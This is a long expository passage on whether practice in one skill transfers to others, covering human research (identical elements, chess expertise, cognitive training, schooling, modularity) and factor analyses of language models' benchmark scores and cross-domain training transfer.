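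Accuracy improved most when the pages looked like the practice pages and the words contained s and p, or e and r, pairs that each include one of the practised letters. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only through elements that the two tasks share, such as a letter to look for or a habit of moving the eyes. This is the theory of identical elements. In an earlier experiment they had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, and one person also got better at judging other shapes, apparently by noticing a constant error in the guesses and allowing for it. That correction works on triangles as well as rectangles, so it counts as a shared element.

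Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough and warned against reading much into any one person's record. The theory also has a weakness that better experiments would not fix, because an "element" can be almost anything. Whenever practice transfers, one can usually find a shared element afterwards. The theory gives firm predictions only where someone has worked out in advance what a skill consists of, which psychologists have done most thoroughly for chess.

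### What a chess master has learned

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players but spend their time on better ones. Masters can also look at a position for five seconds and then set it up again almost perfectly from memory.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. All three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master's advantage disappeared, so it did not come simply from a better memory.

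Chase and Simon explained the difference by chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as one item. Someone who reads English can remember "elephant" as one word, but has to remember the same letters one by one if they are jumbled. Chase and Simon identified the chunks by timing the players as they put the pieces back. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because one defended the other. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related little more often than they would be by chance. The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three kinds: chains of pawns, the standard defensive formation around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

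The master recalled about eight chunks per position and the beginner about five, but if short-term memory holds a fixed number of chunks, the master's should have been larger, not more numerous. Chase and Simon suggested that he might group chunks into larger patterns, or work out where some pieces were from his knowledge of similar games. The study also tested only three players, although their scores agreed well with de Groot's. Later experiments showed that strong players do keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because familiar patterns sometimes occur by chance.

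A common estimate is that a chess master knows some 50,000 chunks, almost all of them specific to chess. If these chunks are most of what years of practice add, the theory of identical elements predicts that learning chess will do very little for other subjects.

### Training programmes and their control groups

Many researchers have tested this prediction by giving children chess lessons and comparing them with children who had none. Others have tried music lessons or exercises for working memory. In one exercise, called n-back, a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item two or three places earlier. Working memory correlates with reasoning, so training that enlarged it might also improve reasoning.

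Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled results on how much children and young adolescents gained in school subjects and mental tests outside the skill they practised. They measured each effect in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.34 is about five points on an IQ scale.

| Training | All studies | Compared with passive controls | Compared with active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
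| Chess | 0.34 | not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A passive control group carries on as normal, while an active one does some other new activity. Children who are doing something new and exciting, and who expect it to make them cleverer, may try harder on the final test. An active control group gets the same boost, so the comparison cancels it out. With active controls, the effects of music and working-memory training were too small to tell apart from zero. Working-memory training did improve scores on other memory tasks by 0.44, but the gains were limited to tasks similar to those the children had practised.

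Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, found the same pattern in 87 publications on children and adults. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports what appear to be their average effects: about 0.8 for tasks nearly identical to the trained ones, 0.3 for other measures of working memory, and less than 0.1 for reasoning, reading and arithmetic.

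Working memory training produced a small measured gain in adults' non-verbal reasoning, with an effect size of 0.10 against active controls and 0.20 against passive ones. But according to *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, the five largest effects came from groups of fewer than 20 people. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's scores rose. There is no obvious reason why being in a control group would make people worse at reasoning, so much of this gain is probably noise.

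Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled earlier meta-analyses of training in chess, music, working memory and video games, covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before correction. When they kept only studies with active controls and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it was 0.00, and no type of training stood out. They concluded that far transfer from such training does not exist.

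That is a little too strong, because their corrected figure for chess rests on only three samples, and no amount of data can rule out a very small effect. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* also cites a meta-analysis in which the type of control group made no difference. A fair placebo is hard to design, too. The Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence* explains that it should be as motivating and challenging as the real training, and that participants must find it plausible that it could make them cleverer. An activity that demanding might also train something, which would hide a real benefit in the comparison. But the hidden benefit can't be large, because even compared with children who did nothing special, children given working-memory training gained only 0.18 standard deviations, or less than three IQ points.

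Far transfer could still exist in a weaker form despite these results. If abilities help one another to grow, as van der Maas and colleagues propose, a gain in one should spread to the rest. But with links as weak as those in their main simulation, a lasting gain of 0.44 in one ability would raise each of the others by only about 0.07, which is within the margin of error of Sala and Gobet's working-memory figure. The training programmes are also short, often about ten hours in total, or roughly two days of school.

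### Schooling

People who stay in education longer score higher on intelligence tests, but they also scored higher as children. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, therefore used only studies with some way of separating the effect of schooling from pupils' prior abilities. They pooled results from 615,812 people and estimated that an extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points, depending on study design.

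The largest estimate, 5.23 points, comes from comparing children born just before and just after a school-entry cut-off, who are almost the same age but start school a year apart. Changes in the law give an estimate of 2.06 points. In the 1960s, for example, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and some districts made the change before others for reasons unrelated to their pupils. Men in the early districts scored about 3.7 points higher for each extra year of schooling when they entered military service. The lowest estimate, 1.20 points, comes from studies that tested people in childhood and again later in life, then compared people with the same early score but different amounts of education.

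Differences in when people were tested, and on what, make it hard to tell whether schooling does most good when it comes early. The children in the birthday studies took their tests at about ten, with school fresh in their minds, while the average age at testing was 48 in the studies of legal changes and 63 in the others. The birthday studies also used far more tests of things schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic.

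The estimate of 1.20 is the least secure. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that measurement error has inflated it. Suppose two eleven-year-olds get the same score, but one is abler and had a bad day. That child is more likely both to go to university and to do well on a test at 60, and the study's estimate will count the difference as an effect of university.

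Schooling does raise test scores, at least at the earlier stages, but it is less clear whether the gain is in g or in more specific skills. If education raised g, scores should rise on every test in proportion to its loading on g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, looked for this pattern in 1,091 people from in and around Edinburgh. Most had taken an intelligence test in 1947, at age 11, and they took ten different tests at about 70. The researchers compared three statistical models, each adjusting for the score at 11. In the first, education affected the later tests only through g. In the second, it affected g and also two particular tests directly. In the third, it had no effect on g and affected individual tests directly.

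The model in which education had no effect on g fitted the data best. Education was linked to better scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on remembering stories. It had no detectable direct effect on the other three, which all involve holding digits, letters or locations in mind for a few seconds. Spearman likewise thought later in life that education has a large influence on specific abilities but normally little or none on g.

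But seven tests out of ten is still a broad benefit, and one of the seven consisted of abstract pattern puzzles, which schools rarely teach. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge may improve reasoning through better strategies and test-taking skills. Checking an answer, or ruling out options before guessing, is useful in almost any test. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, these habits are identical elements shared by many tests, so schooling could raise scores on all of them without changing any underlying general capacity. Ritchie and colleagues' evidence for this is suggestive, though not decisive. They studied one generation in one part of Scotland, and the effect they were trying to explain was small. Even in the model where education acted only through g, it explained just 2% of the differences in g.

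### Specialised mechanisms

One would expect limited transfer if the mind consisted of separate mechanisms for separate jobs. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor made this idea precise with his concept of a module. A module deals with one kind of input and works quickly and involuntarily. The rest of the mind has access only to its output, which is fairly simple, and not to the steps in between. A module also has its own fixed circuits in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops in children at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order. Fodor did not insist that a module has all of these properties in full. He cared most about encapsulation, which means that a module can't draw on what the rest of the mind knows. For example, in a well-known illusion, two equal lines appear to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal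 to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal.

Fodor thought the senses and language were modular but reasoning was not, because a person deciding what to believe may need to use anything they know. Chess skill isn't a module in his sense either. Recognising a chunk, or familiar group of pieces, is fast and may well be automatic, but children don't develop the ability on a fixed schedule, and most people never develop it. So a skill can be highly specialised without a mechanism that evolved for it.

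The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby went much further than Fodor, proposing that reasoning, too, consists of many evolved modules, a view called massive modularity. They argued that a good rule for choosing food works badly for choosing a partner, and that a learner with no built-in guidance would have too many possibilities to consider.

Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to turn over only the cards that could break the rule "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter of people choose the correct cards, D and 7. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards read beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the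 16-year-old. The logic is the same in both versions. Cosmides concluded that people have a mechanism for catching cheats, which only the drinking version triggers.

Others have explained the result without a module. People may have learned how permission works in general, or the story about drinking may make it obvious which cards matter. Fodor objected to massive modularity because something has to decide that a problem is about cheating before sending it to the module for cheating, and whatever does this has to consider problems of every kind.

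### Abilities that come apart

Brain injuries provide more direct evidence of separate mechanisms. In 1953 a surgeon treated a patient known as H.M. for epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes. Afterwards H.M. could repeat a string of digits normally but could not form lasting memories of new events. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., with the opposite problem. He could repeat only one or two digits reliably, yet he learned lists of words at a normal rate. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. If lasting memories were simply harder to form, any damage might affect them first, which could explain H.M.'s case but not K.F.'s. H.M.'s IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 after it, so a person can lose an ability this important and still do well on an intelligence test.

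Even a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities rely on separate modules. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to read words. Some kinds of damage impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and others did the reverse, although no part of the network worked on only one sort of word. A double dissociation shows at least that the two abilities do not depend on all the same parts in the same way.

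Savants are people with one outstanding skill and serious difficulties in much of the rest of life. Some can immediately name the day of the week for any date. Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who could read, write or speak between 15 and 20 languages but lived in sheltered accommodation because he couldn't look after himself.

Cases like Christopher's show that people can be very skilled without high general ability. They are consistent with the positive manifold, which allows for exceptions. The skills are also sometimes less isolated than they look. For example, calendar calculators with higher IQs tend to be more skilled. Many savants are also autistic, and autistic people often do considerably better on abstract pattern puzzles than on standard IQ tests, so a low IQ score may understate their ability to reason.

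### Brain regions that many tasks share

The neuroscientist John Duncan argues that the mind is not specialised throughout. He gave the name "multiple-demand system" to certain patches of the frontal and parietal lobes that become active in tasks that seem to have nothing else in common. In 2013 he, Evelina Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people doing easy and hard versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. They analysed each brain separately, because averaging over different brains can make two neighbouring specialised areas look like one general area. Within each person, the same patches were generally more active during the hard version, whatever the task.

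Activity in a brain region doesn't show that a task needs that region, so Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and others studied 80 patients with brain injuries. The more of the multiple-demand system a patient had lost, the further their fluid reasoning had fallen below the level expected from their ability before the injury. The amount of damage elsewhere did not predict this loss. In later work, damage to the brain's language areas predicted trouble producing words but not trouble reasoning.

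The brain therefore seems to have both specialised areas, such as those for language, and areas that contribute to almost any difficult task. This is good evidence against every skill having its own machinery, but weaker evidence for a single general capacity. The multiple-demand system consists of several regions, which may do different things, and the scans can't show whether a region performs the same operation in arithmetic as in remembering locations. The results would fit equally well with a few attention processes shared by many tasks, as process overlap theory proposes.

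### Learning a skill and transferring it

Shared brain regions and correlated test scores are compatible with the near absence of far transfer, because a person can use a capacity to learn something without enlarging that capacity. Even if people use much of the same machinery for chess and mathematics, learning chess need not make them better at mathematics.

Suppose that Ana learns 12 chess patterns an hour and Ben learns eight, and that the difference is due to general ability. After 500 hours of practice, Ana knows 6,000 patterns and Ben knows 4,000. In a large group of people like them, chess skill would correlate with general ability, even though practice had not changed anyone's general ability. If Ana and Ben then took up Russian, Ana would again learn faster, but chess would not give either of them a head start. The correlation need not be very high, because people also differ in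 how much they practise. If Ben practises for 1,000 hours and Ana stops at 500, he will know 8,000 patterns and probably beat her.

Cognitive ability correlates only modestly with chess skill. In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24, so cognitive ability accounts for about 6% of the differences in chess skill. The correlations for fluid reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed were almost the same. Chess skill was more closely related to ability with numbers (0.35) than to visual and spatial ability (0.13).

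The correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 among young players but only 0.11 among adults, and it was also lower among ranked players than unranked ones. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that as people gain expertise, they rely more on what they have learned and less on general ability. A master, for example, recognises that a king is in danger without having to work it out as a beginner would. But selection could also explain the drop. If people who find chess hard give it up, those who remain will be more alike in ability, which makes the correlation smaller. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite research in which general ability still predicted job performance however experienced people were, contrary to what Ericsson's argument would suggest.

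Chess players also score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, according to Sala and Gobet. Chess might make people cleverer, or able people might take up chess more often and learn it faster. The difference in scores alone fits both explanations equally well, but the training studies make the first unlikely, so the second is much more plausible.

Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out that practice at one task might leave a person no better at another, but able to learn it more quickly. The training studies address this only indirectly, because most tested people soon after the training ended and did not measure how fast they learned something new. School mathematics is a partial exception, since children keep learning it while they take chess or music lessons, but the better-controlled studies show little sign of a benefit there either.

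These findings limit how much one can infer from a person's skill. Chollet argued that a human chess champion must have a general ability to learn, but on Burgoyne and colleagues' average figure, someone two standard deviations above the typical player in skill would be expected to have an IQ only about seven points higher, or about three points higher on the adult figure for fluid reasoning. It would help to know how long the player took to become that good, because someone who did it in a year must have learned quickly, while someone who took twenty years may only have been persistent.

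## Whether language models have a general factor

The calculation that produces g works on any table of scores, so researchers have tried it on language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers, such as a thousand arithmetic problems or a few hundred multiple-choice questions about law. The table has a row for every model and a column for every benchmark. Researchers correlate the columns with one another and look for factors.

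Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, describe the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive. A general factor shows that models that do well on some benchmarks also do well on others, which could be true even if models did not resemble minds. The samples also differ, because psychologists try to test a representative sample of some population, while language models have no natural population. Developers build each model to beat its predecessors, often on the same benchmarks used to find the factor.

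### The early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Correlations between tasks were mostly positive, averaging 0.56, and three factors summarised them best. These were comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage; reasoning, including arithmetic problems; and how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text. Together they accounted for 82% of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models have more than one underlying ability.

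But the three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and text prediction, and 0.22 for reasoning and text prediction. The method that gave vocabulary's loading on g gives comprehension a loading of √(0.51 × 0.43/0.22) on a general factor. This is almost exactly 1, so these data contain a general factor that is practically the same as comprehension. Neither the three-factor description nor the general-factor one deserves much trust, because the three-factor model fitted poorly and, with so few language models, the true correlation between reasoning and text prediction could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.53.

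Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). The weaker text prediction makes sense, since a model that has learned to answer questions no longer imitates web pages. These results suggest that one change to a model can improve one ability and weaken another.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had many more models to choose from. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed results for 3,862, but many were slight variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac removed the near-duplicates to avoid counting almost the same model many times. They kept 591 models, with scores on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, general knowledge and common sense.

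The language models' scores on the 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50%. These figures overstate the difference between models and people. Measurement error lowers correlations, and benchmarks have little of it because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, where measurement error should be larger, the average correlation was 0.63. All 12 tests also relied on text, so a closer comparison is with the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, which correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60.

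Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities below the general factor, as in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. A statistical model with those four abilities gave no sensible solution, and they found only one smaller factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

Ilić and Gignac were also careful not to call the general factor intelligence, because it could reflect achievement instead. Much of the test material may have been in the models' training data, which was also Chollet's complaint. A pupil who has attended more lessons will beat a classmate in both history and biology without learning either subject faster, and the scores of such pupils would also produce a general factor. Ilić and Gignac left the question open and cited a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued in 2011, after IBM's computer Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write a new set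 of IQ tests for the computer, and at the harder of two levels, its programmers could not add any data or methods after learning what the tests were.

### One scale for every model

Newer studies have found the same pattern in stronger models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares benchmarks by rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which they place the models. The median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 when both are in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 when they are in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics benchmark. The median is much more reliable than the figure for any single pair, because some pairs have only about five models in common. With so few models, even two unrelated benchmarks would reach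 a correlation of 0.7 about one time in nine.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for creativity. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six creative domains, and it was stable across random subsets of 60 models. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the assumption behind many leaderboards, that every benchmark measures an unrelated ability, naive, and correlations this high show that this assumption is wrong.

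Epoch AI turned the pattern into a measuring scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a single capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 140 and the slope is 0.1, a model at 130 should score about 27% and a model at 150 about 73%. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results together. Epoch can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. Apart from the curve, the formula is Spearman's equation with one general factor.

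The index assumes a single factor, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index's predictions match models' actual scores very well. The match would have been poor if the benchmarks had been mostly independent. The fit varies, with correlations between the index and individual benchmarks ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

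Maimon and colleagues found eight factors, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning, rather than one in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Much of the difference comes from the method. They assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them, and they kept enough factors to cover 85% of the variance. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number. As with Thurstone's separate abilities, the one-factor and eight-factor descriptions can both fit the same scores, but the eight-factor one preserves details that an average hides. For example, two models had almost equal ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, but quite different profiles across the eight skills.

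One way to choose between a general index and several factors is to hide a benchmark's scores and see which predicts them better. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) did this with 421 model configurations. It concludes that, for benchmarks of economically valuable work, testing the structure of the scores gives a different answer from testing prediction, so the number of factors may depend on what they are used for.

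### Later models are better at everything

If a school gave a vocabulary test, an arithmetic test and a running race to children aged 4 to 16, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age, but most factor analyses of language models combine models from different years.

Krakauer found that a model's release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the differences in scores on five common benchmarks. Among the 19 models with complete results, the first component covered 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component still covered 77% of the remaining variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive. Release dates therefore make the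 general factor look stronger than it is, but they don't fully account for it.

Krakauer also divided the models by period and analysed each group separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Number of models | Variance covered by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
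| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The drop from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that writing out the working helps greatly with hard mathematics and much less with recalling facts, so general ability begins to split into two factors.

However, the last period contains only four models, which Krakauer concedes are too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ from one another in only three independent ways, so the first component is bound to be large. By a rough calculation, it would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the models' scores on four benchmarks were completely unrelated, so a figure of 64% is hardly evidence of anything. When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component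 stayed above 90% throughout.

Benchmarks that have become too easy could also lower the figure. When nearly every model gets more than 90% of the answers right, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which does not correlate with scores on other benchmarks.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that, once he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows from the arithmetic of removing the component, whether or not the models have specialised. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a high score on one benchmark has to be balanced by lower scores on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average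 correlation to about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, and they include competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

### Size, training data and missing specialists

Larger models, which have more weights, also tend to be better at everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's size and its score on the general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is little more than a stand-in for size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share and rose with size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in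 which size influences several abilities, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three substantial ones that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

The dominant factor broke up even when Kearns fitted the S-shaped curve without size, and the three factors came out at 41%, 37% and 14%. When he adjusted the scores directly for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about as high as the average in human tests, so size accounts for only part of the positive manifold.

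Whether to adjust for size is also debatable. If a larger network learns every subject better, size may be the physical basis of a general capacity, as some psychologists have suggested for the brain. Adjusting for it would then remove part of what one is trying to measure. Release date is harder to interpret, because later models have had more computing power and better training methods, but also more practice on material designed to improve particular scores.

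Shared training data could produce a general factor without any general capacity. Most language models learned from overlapping collections of internet text. A developer who trains a model on twice as much of this text includes more law, medicine and code, so scores in all three should rise together even if learning law doesn't help the model with medicine.

Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. Krakauer points out that this creates a feedback loop that psychological testing does not have. Epoch AI warns that its index may overestimate models whose developers have worked to raise particular scores, and mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more often. If every developer works on the same dozen benchmarks, scores on all of them will rise together.

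Finally, these samples contain very few specialised systems. Suppose ten language models score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 in law, and each gets the same score in chess as in law. The correlation between the two skills is 1. Now add ten chess engines that all score 100 in chess and 0 in law. The correlation falls to about −0.2, although the language models' scores haven't changed. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general index, which a chess engine could never provide, and it says that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own domain. The positive manifold has so far been found among systems built to be good at many things, so it is no guide to a system built for only one.

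### Uneven abilities

Researchers often call language models' abilities jagged, meaning that a model can solve very hard problems but fail at tasks most people find easy. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that this jaggedness is inconsistent with models having only one to three underlying capabilities.

Language models can have a general factor and still be much better at some skills than others, because factor analysis compares models with one another, not with people. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 in law and 30, 20 and 10 on picture puzzles. The correlation is exactly 1, and a single factor describes the scores perfectly, yet every model is 60 points better at law. Rescaling each test to an average of zero removes any weakness the models share from the scores.

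Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. One was a search for tokens hidden in boxes, in which a good player avoids reopening boxes for no reason. With the boxes shown as a picture, the 11 human participants averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one, and mostly had trouble remembering where they had looked. Several models scored close to zero on the hard version, even though they had a full record of their earlier moves and the people did not. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a written description accompanied the picture. On purely written versions of the three tests, the best models matched or beat people. The models mostly had trouble using what was in an image.

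A strong general factor does limit how uneven models can be relative to one another. If one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in every benchmark, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.75. A model two standard deviations above average on one benchmark should then be 1.5 above average on another, and if scores follow a bell curve, only about 1% of such models will be below average on the second. The figure for people was about 9% in the earlier example of vocabulary and reasoning. So language models are less uneven relative to one another than people are, though they are very uneven by human standards.

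A general factor therefore can't show where a model will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* instead uses 18 scales to rate what a question demands, such as knowledge or reasoning, and builds ability profiles from these ratings for 15 models across 63 tasks. The profiles predicted success on individual questions better than the statistical methods they were compared with, especially on unfamiliar tasks. A model's profile depends on what the questions require, not on how other models did. The profiles don't rule out a general factor, since a model that is high on one scale may tend to be high on most of the others.

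### One ability, or many that developers pay for

In late 2025, Epoch AI examined what benchmark scores reflect besides general capability. The first component explained about half of the variance, close to the human figure, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second component was only borderline significant. It had high weights for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, for example by operating a computer. Its weights were negative for image and video understanding and for very hard mathematics.

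The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which earned the component the nickname "Claudiness". Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made models from the same company look more alike than they are. But the component matches Anthropic's well-known emphasis on agentic coding.

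Epoch AI describes two worlds in which one component would dominate the scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must work on each one separately. They do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything. The history of AI has examples that look like each world. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at go, could do nothing else. But language models trained to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks.

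Scores alone can't show whether a general factor comes from an ability inside the models or from something external, such as developers' budgets. Suppose a model's score on each skill depends on how much its developer spent on that skill. If developers' overall budgets account for three-quarters of the variation in every skill, and their priorities account for the rest and vary independently from skill to skill, any two skills will correlate at 0.75. Factor analysis would then find one general factor explaining 75% of the variance, the same figure that Haznitrama and colleagues found, even though the factor reflected budgets and not an ability inside the models. A general ability that accounted for three-quarters of the variation in every skill would produce the same correlations.

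Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, because it seems to reflect a company's priorities. If Anthropic's work on agentic coding had raised a single underlying ability, its models should have become exceptional at advanced mathematics too. Epoch AI calls this only a bit of evidence, which seems right for a component that barely stands out from noise. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is probably better evidence. This data includes RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring for particular industries. But the spending has another explanation, since practice in one industry might also improve a model's work in others.

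If the general factor in language models reflects a deep underlying ability, progress on popular tasks also brings progress on tasks that nobody has worked on. If it is contingent on developers improving many separate skills at once, they have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. Epoch AI sees no reason in principle why developers couldn't keep adding skills this way, but general progress would continue only while they had the money to fund it.

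Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task that their developers had no reason to train for, using questions that cannot have been in the training data. If the results still rise with general capability, that would favour the deep world. Such a test is hard to do well because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Benchmarks on which the best models fail may also attract more attention, which would make the published ones a biased sample.

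The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come fairly close to this proposal, and the results were mixed. A model's combined score correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, as one would expect in the deep world. But scores on the tests' abstract picture puzzles had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). The puzzle scores did correlate at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's visual puzzles, but across only six models. No comparison included more than ten models, so all these figures are imprecise, and developers may have trained some of the models on similar puzzles.

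For both people and language models, training experiments are a better test than more correlations. They are easier to control with language models because a researcher can copy a model exactly, train one copy on a single domain, leave the other alone, and attribute any difference between them to the training. Pupils differ from the start and also learn outside the experiment.

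## How training in one domain changes a neural network elsewhere

Because a language model uses one set of weights for everything, training it on one task can change how it does another. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network sums that involve adding one, then sums that involve adding two, and it quickly lost the first skill.

Transfer is positive if training on one task improves performance on another, and negative if it makes performance worse. Researchers call it forgetting when a model gets worse at something it could already do.

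### Why one update affects other tasks

A network's error on a task is its loss. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use a standard approximation for what a step taken on domain 1 does to the loss on domain 2:

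L(θ − ηg₁; D₂) ≈ L(θ; D₂) − η⟨g₁, g₂⟩

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, and g₁ and g₂ for the gradients on the two domains. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and its gradient is (3, 1) on maths and (2, −1) on programming. The dot product of these gradients is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. With a step size of 0.01, a training step on maths also lowers the programming loss by about 0.05, because reducing the first weight improves both tasks. If the gradient on poetry is (−2, 1), the dot product is −5, and the same step raises the poetry loss by about 0.05, because poetry improves when the first weight increases. The loss on a task with gradient (1, −3) is almost unchanged, because the dot product is 0. Training on one task therefore helps another where both use the same features, but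 interferes with it where the same weights have to do different things for each task.

The approximation can't replace training experiments, because it only holds for a single small step, and training takes hundreds or thousands. It is also symmetric, so a step on logic should help science exactly as much as an equal step on science helps logic, but the effects of whole training runs are often lopsided. In *Gym-V* (2026), which trained models on visual tasks, training on logic raised scores on a group of cognition tasks by 11.0 points, while training on cognition raised logic scores by only 5.8.

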